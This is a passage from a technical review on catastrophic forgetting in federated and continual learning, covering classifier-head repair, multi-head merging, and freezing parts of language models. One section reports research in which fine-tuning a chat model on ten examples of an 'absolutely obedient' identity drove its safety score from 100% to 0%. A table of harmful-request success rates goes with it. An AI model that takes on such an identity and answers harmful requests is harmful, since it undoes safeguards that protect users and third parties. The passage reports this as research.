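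*Federated Learning with Partial Model Personalization* argues that fine-tuning only part of a network can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning all of it. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network in this test, so their result doesn't contradict this claim. Fine-tuning only the head would still push down the head's rows for absent classes, but restoring the old head would fully recover the shared model.

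### Retraining the head after federated training

In *No Fear of Heterogeneity*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare each layer's activations across ten clients that had trained a small convolutional network on an unequal split of CIFAR-10. Similarity was lower in the upper layers and lowest at the head's output, and Luo and colleagues conclude that the head is the main reason for the loss of accuracy.

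The comparison doesn't isolate the head, though, because the head's output also reflects differences that built up in every layer below. CKA is also biased towards high values in layers with many activations, which can make the head's ten outputs look less similar by comparison.

Their repair method, CCVR, leaves the body alone and retrains the head on synthetic features:

1. Each client runs its images through the finished body and computes the average and covariance of the features for each of its classes.
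2. The server combines these into one average μ_c and one covariance matrix Σ_c for each class c. The combined covariance includes the differences between the clients' averages.
3. The server draws artificial feature vectors from a normal distribution with that average and covariance.
4. It retrains the head on these vectors with cross-entropy.

The server receives no images or features of individual images, though the averages and covariances still reveal something about each client's data. Luo and colleagues also retrained the head on the real features of all the clients' training images, to find the most that such a repair could achieve. In another test, they added a penalty that kept each client's head close to the shared one during training.

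| CIFAR-10 split | Federated averaging | With penalty on head changes | With CCVR | Head retrained on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 (mildest) | 68.6% | 68.8% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| α = 0.1 | 58.6% | 59.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% |
| α = 0.05 (most unequal) | 52.3% | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.5% |

CCVR achieved at least half of the possible gain in every row. The penalty achieved almost none of it, so limiting changes to the head during training helped much less than retraining it afterwards.

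The last column also weakens the claim that the head is the main problem. Federated averaging lost 16.3 points between the mildest and the most unequal split, and it still lost 15.0 points with the head retrained on all the real data. Retraining the head improved every model by four to six points, but it removed little of the extra damage from more unequal data. That damage must be mostly in the features, at least in the sense that no retrained linear head could undo it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that repairing the head isn't enough on very unequal data, and that learning good features matters more.

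The benefit also varies between datasets. CCVR raised accuracy from 60.2% to 70.0% on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with similar images from ImageNet, but added only 0.35 points on CIFAR-100. Dong and colleagues found gains of only 0.1 to 2.0 points on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and argue that synthetic features of different classes overlap too much when there are many classes. Luo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results suggest another explanation, that the head needed little correction. Even retraining it on real features added only 0.6 points, so better synthetic features could hardly have helped.

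Li and colleagues found no benefit from CCVR in their main CIFAR-10 comparison at α = 0.1 (52.5% with it, 52.8% without). In another series of runs, with eight local epochs per client, CCVR reached 55.0% and federated averaging 32.6%. Both methods varied by several points between runs, but the 22-point difference is too large to dismiss. Longer local training probably makes the head more biased, which leaves more for CCVR to correct.

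SphereFed includes a more exact repair. Because it uses squared error, the best head for the final body has a formula:

W* = (Σ_k V_k)⁻¹ (Σ_k U_k)

Here V_k is the sum of z zᵀ over client k's examples, where z is the scaled features, and U_k is the sum of z tᵀ, where t is the list of correct outputs. Each client sends both sums once, and the server computes the same head it would have got by collecting all the features. In a test that started from SphereFed's fixed head, this repair raised accuracy by 0.95 points on unequal CIFAR-100 data and by 0.08 points on evenly mixed data. CCVR added 0.43 points on the same unequal data. So repairing the head later adds little accuracy when the body has been trained towards a good fixed head.

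### Several heads, merged every round

Hydra, from Tirana and colleagues, addresses the unequal accuracy that results when a split-learning server trains its upper layers on one client after another. It gives the server G copies of the last two layers, which serve as heads, and trains them as follows:

1. Before training, each client tells the server how many examples it has of each class.
2. The server assigns each head a class or a group of classes. The heads take turns receiving the unassigned client with the most examples of their class, so every head gets about the same number of clients.
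3. Each client's batch passes through the shared layers and then through its group's head. The loss updates that head and the shared layers, but no other head.
4. At the end of the round, the server averages the heads, h ← Σ_g (n_g/n) h_g, where n_g is the number of examples in group g. All groups continue from the average, and the final model has a single head.

Tirana and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with MobileNet, when 80% of each client's images came from one class and the server took the clients in random order:

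| Method | Accuracy | Performance gap | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split training with one head | 35% | 46.4 points | 56 points |
| Hydra, 2 heads | 47% | 34 | |
| Hydra, 5 heads | 57% | 23.1 | |
| Hydra, 10 heads | 66.5% | 13.4 | 9 |
| Ordinary multi-head method | 47% | 36.6 | 25 |
| Federated averaging | 55% | 15.7 | 14 |
| MergeSFL | 65% | 21 | 13 |

Hydra's smaller drop from peak is direct evidence that it forgets less between rounds, and this did not reduce its accuracy. With ten heads, the performance gap was close to the ten points that Tirana and colleagues found on evenly mixed data, although accuracy on that data was 80%.

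An example shows why averaging could matter. Suppose two groups of clients have images whose features don't distinguish cats from dogs. Group A has 80% cats and group B has 80% dogs. The head can only learn a single bias d, the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog". Training on A moves d to log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which gives cats a probability of 80%, and training on B moves it to −1.39. A single head trained on A and then B therefore ends at −1.39 and favours dogs. Two separate heads keep both values, but each is wrong for the combined data, and the network still needs a way to select one. Averaging the two biases gives zero, which correctly gives both animals a probability of 50%.

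Isolating the groups within the round also matters, because otherwise they would overwrite each other before the server could average anything. This fits the improvement from two heads to ten, since with two heads, one for animals and one for everything else, each head still trains in turn on clients with several different main classes.

The 47% for an ordinary multi-head method suggests that isolation isn't enough, and Tirana and colleagues call averaging the key feature of Hydra. But Hydra and the multi-head method also train differently, so comparing them can't show how much averaging contributes. Running Hydra with the same groups but without averaging would test this more cleanly.

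Averaging alone doesn't explain Hydra's lead over federated averaging either, because federated averaging merges the whole network. Hydra merges only ten heads rather than one copy per client, and it trains its middle layers on all the clients in sequence, which gives those layers many more successive updates.

MergeSFL nearly matched Hydra's accuracy by merging features from several clients into the same batch, which balances the classes before each update. Hydra instead balances the heads' changes after each round. Both results fit the idea that a shared head needs updates that reflect all the classes together. MergeSFL requires clients to stay synchronised, and Hydra requires them to reveal their class counts.

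Hydra doesn't help in every case. On TinyImageNet with a moderately unequal split (α = 0.3), accuracy was 45% with and without it, and the performance gap narrowed only from 46 to 44 points. On a more unequal split (α = 0.1), Hydra raised accuracy from 31% to 41%. Making the heads longer didn't clearly help MobileNet and made results worse for ResNet-101, which Tirana and colleagues attribute to drift between the separately trained copies.

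## Does the answer change for pretrained and language models?

Many of the image networks described so far learned their features from the task sequence itself. A network pretrained on a large, varied dataset already has features that separate many classes, so it can learn a new task with smaller changes to the body. But the head's rows for new classes still start untrained, and however good the features are, training on new examples changes the rows of absent classes so that those classes score lower. Pretraining should therefore reduce feature drift more than it reduces forgetting in the head.

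### Pretrained image networks

The replay experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues fit this expectation. In their pretrained vision transformer and ResNet-50, deep forgetting was negligible even with the smallest replay buffers, but shallow forgetting remained.

This wasn't a controlled test of pretraining, though. On CIFAR-100, the pretrained network was a transformer with 86 million parameters, trained for 40 epochs on the first task, while the network trained from scratch was a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, trained for 200. A pretrained body may also have little to forget, because its features may already separate a task's classes well when training on that task begins.

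If the features stay good while the head goes wrong, one can change the body cautiously and repair the head afterwards. SLCA ("slow learner with classifier alignment", 2023) does this, and *GLAM* (2025) reuses its repair step. GLAM merges adapters, which are small modules, from different tasks. It then freezes the body and retrains the head on artificial features, drawing 128 per class from a normal distribution with that class's stored mean and variances. CCVR repairs federated heads in much the same way, but it also uses the covariances between features. GLAM computes each class's statistics just after learning its task, so they go out of date if the features later change.

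*PACE* (2026), a method for pretrained audio networks, limits the head's training instead. In the first training session, it gives the head a much lower learning rate than the body. It trains the head briefly while the body is frozen, then freezes the head while it tunes the body's upper layers. It makes its final predictions with a classifier computed from a formula, which avoids the biases a trained head accumulates.

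Tran, Vargas and Than (2026) warn in *LCA* that tuning the body only at the start quickly becomes less effective as tasks multiply and their data diverge. Their method instead merges what the body learns from every task, then realigns the head with an additional loss.

### The number of trained layers affects which method wins

Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, compared five methods against forgetting while training the last one, two, three, six or all eight blocks of a ResNet-18. They used five image datasets and 11 task orders for each. To compare the rankings at two depths, they computed Kendall's τ:

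τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in a different order) / (all pairs)

Average agreement ranged from 0.49 on Fashion MNIST to 0.79 on KMNIST, which means that one to three of the ten possible pairs of the five methods typically swapped order. The largest disagreements were between training very few blocks and training all of them. Forgetting generally rose with the number of trained blocks.

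These results don't transfer directly to pretrained networks. The ResNet-18 started from random weights, so any block that didn't train stayed random, and the upper blocks had to learn from random features. Iordache and colleagues also gave the network the task identity at test time. They kept each method's settings the same at every depth, so a method may have dropped in the ranking only because its penalty was too strong for that depth. Methods with similar accuracy can also swap places by chance. The study still gives good reason to doubt a ranking obtained at a single depth.

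### What counts as the head in a language model?

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its head is the output projection, a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary. The score of token t is w_t · h, where w_t is the token's row and h is the feature vector the body produces for the text so far. Translations, medical answers and computer code all use the same matrix, so there is usually no separate head for each task.

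This head can also be large. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and 896 features, so its output projection holds 136 million weights, more than a quarter of the model. In ResNet-18 with 100 classes, the head holds about half a percent of the weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B also ties its embeddings, so the output projection matrix also turns input tokens into vectors. Freezing the head of such a model freezes its input layer too.

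Forgetting can also take a different form. A model trained to answer counting questions may start to describe every photograph by counting the things in it. It may still recognise everything in the picture, but its next-token distribution has shifted towards numbers.

### Old answers that return after a little training

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, suspected that much apparent forgetting is of this kind. They trained the chat model LLaMa-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, absolutely obedient identity. Its safety score, the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten other harmful requests, paired with refusals from the original model, raised the score to about 99%.

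For a cleaner test, they invented 200,000 people with six facts each, such as a birthday and an employer. A new language model first read statements about 100,000 of them, then learned to answer questions about the same people (task 0). Next it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had not seen before (task 1). Within the first 150 training steps of task 1, accuracy on task 0 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

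Zheng and colleagues checked whether the model still retained the facts by retraining copies of it for one pass through half of the task 0 questions and testing them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps, and to 96% for copies saved at the end of task 1.

This is stronger evidence of memory than most linear probes provide. A probe can separate cats from dogs using features learned from other tasks, but one person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's, so the model must have kept the facts. However, the retraining updated more than the head, so the test doesn't show which part of the model was damaged.

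Zheng and colleagues distinguish underlying knowledge from task alignment, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They write performance as the sum of the two, but the model needs both, since knowing a birthday doesn't help if the model can't produce it when asked. They call it "spurious forgetting" when a model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

### Why freezing the lower layers can help

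Their remedy freezes the input embeddings and the lowest layers, at the opposite end of the network from the head:

| Method | Accuracy on task 0 | Accuracy on task 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of examples the model generated itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Lowest eight layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest seven layers frozen, with early stopping | 44.2% | 99.9% |
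| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing worked much better than the other methods that use no old data, but its 44% is still less than half of the 96% that brief retraining could recover.

A change in a lower layer alters the input of every layer above it, so small shifts can add up before they reach the head. Zheng and colleagues describe this with a simplified network of L linear layers, each of which adds its result to its input. If training changes each layer by at most ε and the original weights are no larger than δ, the final features of an input X move by at most about

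L ε (1 + δ)^(L−1) ‖X‖

Freezing layers reduces the number that contribute to the shift. This bound counts all layers equally, so it doesn't explain why the lowest ones should be frozen. That choice is based on measurements of the weights. The first 150 steps of task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as task 0 had, which suggests that they were undoing task 0's alignment. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, most clearly in the lower layers. Freezing those layers makes the model more likely to reuse the way of answering questions it learned in task 0.

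The best number of frozen layers varied widely between practical tests. In some cases, Zheng and colleagues froze the layers only after training the whole model on the first task.

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best version with frozen layers | Six lowest layers frozen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeed (lower is better) | 99.8% | 1.2% (six layers) | 1.2% |
| Eight instruction-following tasks, score | 47.4 | 53.2 (three layers) | 51.9 |
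| Editing facts, success rate | 62.5% | 70.9% (one layer, after first task) | 51.5% |
| Learning new concepts, accuracy on trained questions | 36.0% | 42.2% (two layers, after first task) | 30.3% |

Freezing six layers was very effective when the new data required little new knowledge, but harmful when the model had to learn facts. The success rate of harmful requests doesn't measure how well the frozen model learned its new identity, so part of the protection may have come from the model learning less.

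### A shift in the body that looks like a biased head

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can lose old facts while the output-head rows that produce their answers barely change. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, then on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without replay, and then slowly declined. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly from the start.

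Their explanation uses a small model in which the inputs for all facts share a common component of strength α. Training on a new fact therefore moves the features of old facts as well. If the new answers all lie in one part of the vocabulary, their error signals agree, and to a first approximation every old feature vector h moves together:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. A common shift s changes the scores from Wh to Wh + Ws, which has the same effect as adding a bias to each token in the head.

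Suppose the model scores Lima 5, Oslo 2 and Kyoto 1 on an old question, and the shift adds 6 to Kyoto's score only. The model now answers Kyoto, although it still ranks Lima above Oslo. The change came from the body, but someone who looked only at the scores could easily blame the head.

The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a fixed length before the head reads it. A large common shift leaves less of that length for the part that identifies an individual fact. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them, so further training reduces it and the old facts become readable again. However, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the later decline.

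To test this in the small model, Palit and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer's update that acted on the shared component and kept the newly trained head. This restored recall of A almost entirely. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored recall of old facts.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found a similar separation with an artificial grammar. Each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, and fine-tuning used only half of them. The model soon stopped producing the missing forms, but it continued for far longer to treat them as equivalent to the others when they appeared in its input. The time until its behaviour changed grew as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until its representation of the forms changed grew as 1/η². The researchers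 saw the same order of events in a model that had learned two languages and then trained on one.

Dropping forms that never appear in the new data is correct learning as well as forgetting, so the quick change isn't necessarily a fault. These results are also consistent with the early shift that Palit and colleagues found, because Luo, Lee and colleagues standardised each feature before comparing hidden states, which would hide a shift common to all inputs.

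### Large forgetting with a fixed output projection

In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions about images. They trained LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in sequence, including counting and reading clocks, and tested it on eight general benchmarks. When comparing which parts of the model to tune, they describe the output projection as frozen.

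Two kinds of layer alternate in the language model. Attention layers bring in information from other positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. The table gives changes in percentage points:

| Part of the language model that trains | Gain on each new skill | Change on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and MLP layers | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| MLP layers | +31.1 | −15.7 |
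| MLP layers without their last matrix | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention layers | +24.9 | −0.6 |
| Attention layers without their last matrix | +14.9 | +0.2 |

Changes to the token rows can't explain the 23-point loss if those rows were frozen. To see what had changed, Zhu and colleagues trained the model on counting, asked it for ordinary captions, and measured the highest probability it gave to any number token at each position. This probability rose as general performance fell, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across methods and training steps. Some of the lost performance also returned when the model trained on a different skill, as one would expect if counting had mainly biased its answers.

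In these models, each layer adds its result to a running sum, and the head computes the output from the final sum. The last matrix of an MLP layer determines what the layer adds. Training this matrix can push many answers towards number tokens even when the head is fixed, which may be why freezing it prevented most of the loss.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the last matrix of an attention layer also adds to the sum, yet training it did little harm. The groups also differ in number of weights. Zhu and colleagues found more direct support when they added Learning without Forgetting, which penalises changes in the output, to MLP training. Both the shift towards numbers and the loss of general performance were then small.

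The pattern was similar in two other models, though less favourable in LLaVA-NeXT. With only the attention layers trained, Qwen2.5-VL gained 0.6 points on the general benchmarks, while LLaVA-NeXT lost 7.7.

### Freezing the output projection itself

Controlled tests of the output projection are still rare. The most thorough is by Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, who trained several language models on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English and code. In each run, they froze the weights with the smallest typical gradients in one part of the model, keeping the number of frozen weights equal across parts. The table shows how much forgetting this removed:

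| Model | Output projection | Input embeddings | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 31.4% | 2.6% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.7% | −0.5% | 0.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 37.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 31.3% | −1.0% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (tied embeddings) | 51.0% | | 12.3% |

Freezing these output weights didn't reduce how well the models learned Korean. Most of them belong to tokens that are rare or absent in the Korean text, so the cause resembles the one in image classifiers, where absent classes receive only downward pushes. Under plain gradient descent, these pushes become tiny as the token's probability falls. But language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by the typical size of the gradient. For a steady gradient g, the step is roughly

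η |g| / (|g| + ε)

where ε is a small constant, normally 10⁻⁸. A gradient of only 5 × 10⁻⁸ still produces 83% of a full step. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts this to 0.05%. Han and colleagues made this change for the output projection alone and removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, again without harming the learning of Korean.

The paper's results suggest that forgetting also involves the body, not just the output rows of missing tokens named in its subtitle. The table compares the output weights with the body's least active weights. When Han and colleagues froze groups of more active body weights, at least one group's freezing removed more forgetting than freezing the output weights did in four of the five models. This usually made the model learn less Korean, though in OLMo freezing one such group removed 25.5% of the forgetting and only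 1% of the learning.

The output projection mattered much less in instruction tuning, where a model learns to follow requests. Alpaca is an English instruction dataset and KoAlpaca a Korean one. These are the reductions in forgetting from freezing a whole part of two models with untied embeddings:

| Frozen part | Pythia-410M, Alpaca | Pythia-410M, KoAlpaca | Pythia-1.4B, Alpaca | Pythia-1.4B, KoAlpaca |
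|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output projection | 2.7% | −3.7% | 0.3% | −1.6% |
| Attention layers | 16.0% | 42.7% | 7.0% | 30.2% |
| MLP layers | 27.9% | 8.2% | 39.7% | 47.8% |

Freezing the entire head barely reduced forgetting, even with Korean data, but raising ε for the head removed about 30% of the forgetting on KoAlpaca in the smaller model and 33% in the larger. Han and colleagues suggest that updates to the rows for common tokens help preserve old abilities, and that freezing the whole head prevents these updates. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because when TinyLlama trained on ordinary Korean text, freezing the whole head worked about as well as raising ε (47.0% and 47.2%).

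Low-rank adapters (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune language models, add small trainable matrices and normally leave the head frozen. Training the head as well increased forgetting 23-fold in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 16-fold in TinyLlama. Restricting the body with an adapter also reduced forgetting. At the same high learning rate, TinyLlama forgot far more with a frozen head and no adapter than with a trainable head and an adapter.

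Han and colleagues tried to repair the output rows after training by removing their shared movement and by resetting some rows, but this recovered less than 5% of the forgetting. Other changes within the same output matrix had partly compensated for the shared movement, and the edits removed either this compensation or the movement it offset. The team didn't retrain the head on old text, which would be closer to the repairs that helped image classifiers.

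Freezing the six lowest layers made forgetting slightly worse in Qwen2.5-0.5B and reduced the learning of Korean by 11%. This is almost the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found with the invented biographies, where the old and new questions had the same format and much the same vocabulary. Learning a new language leaves many old tokens without examples, and freezing the lower layers does not protect those tokens' rows.

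### Fine-tuning across clients

Differences between clients can also damage a pretrained language model. Huo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Adaptive Transformer Block Expansion in Federated Fine-Tuning*, tuned RoBERTa-base to recognise paraphrases, using either pooled data or ten clients. They then tested it on three other language tasks and compared it with models that hadn't first trained on paraphrases. Accuracy was about 4.5% to 12% lower after pooled training, and 13% to 31% lower after federated training with the most unequal clients. (The paper's introduction gives different ranges, 11–14% and 17–27%, but the order is the same.)

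RoBERTa can't perform those three tasks without fine-tuning, so the drop reflects how useful the model remains for other tasks rather than the loss of a skill it already had. Adapters and low-rank updates still led to losses of roughly 9% to 29%.

Huo and colleagues instead freeze all the original layers and insert new trainable ones. The new layers start with zero weights, so they don't affect the model at first, and each client trains a selection suited to its data and computing power. Adding three layers substantially reduced the losses on the other tasks. The experiments don't freeze or replace the head separately, so they can't show how much of the damage from federated training occurs in the head.
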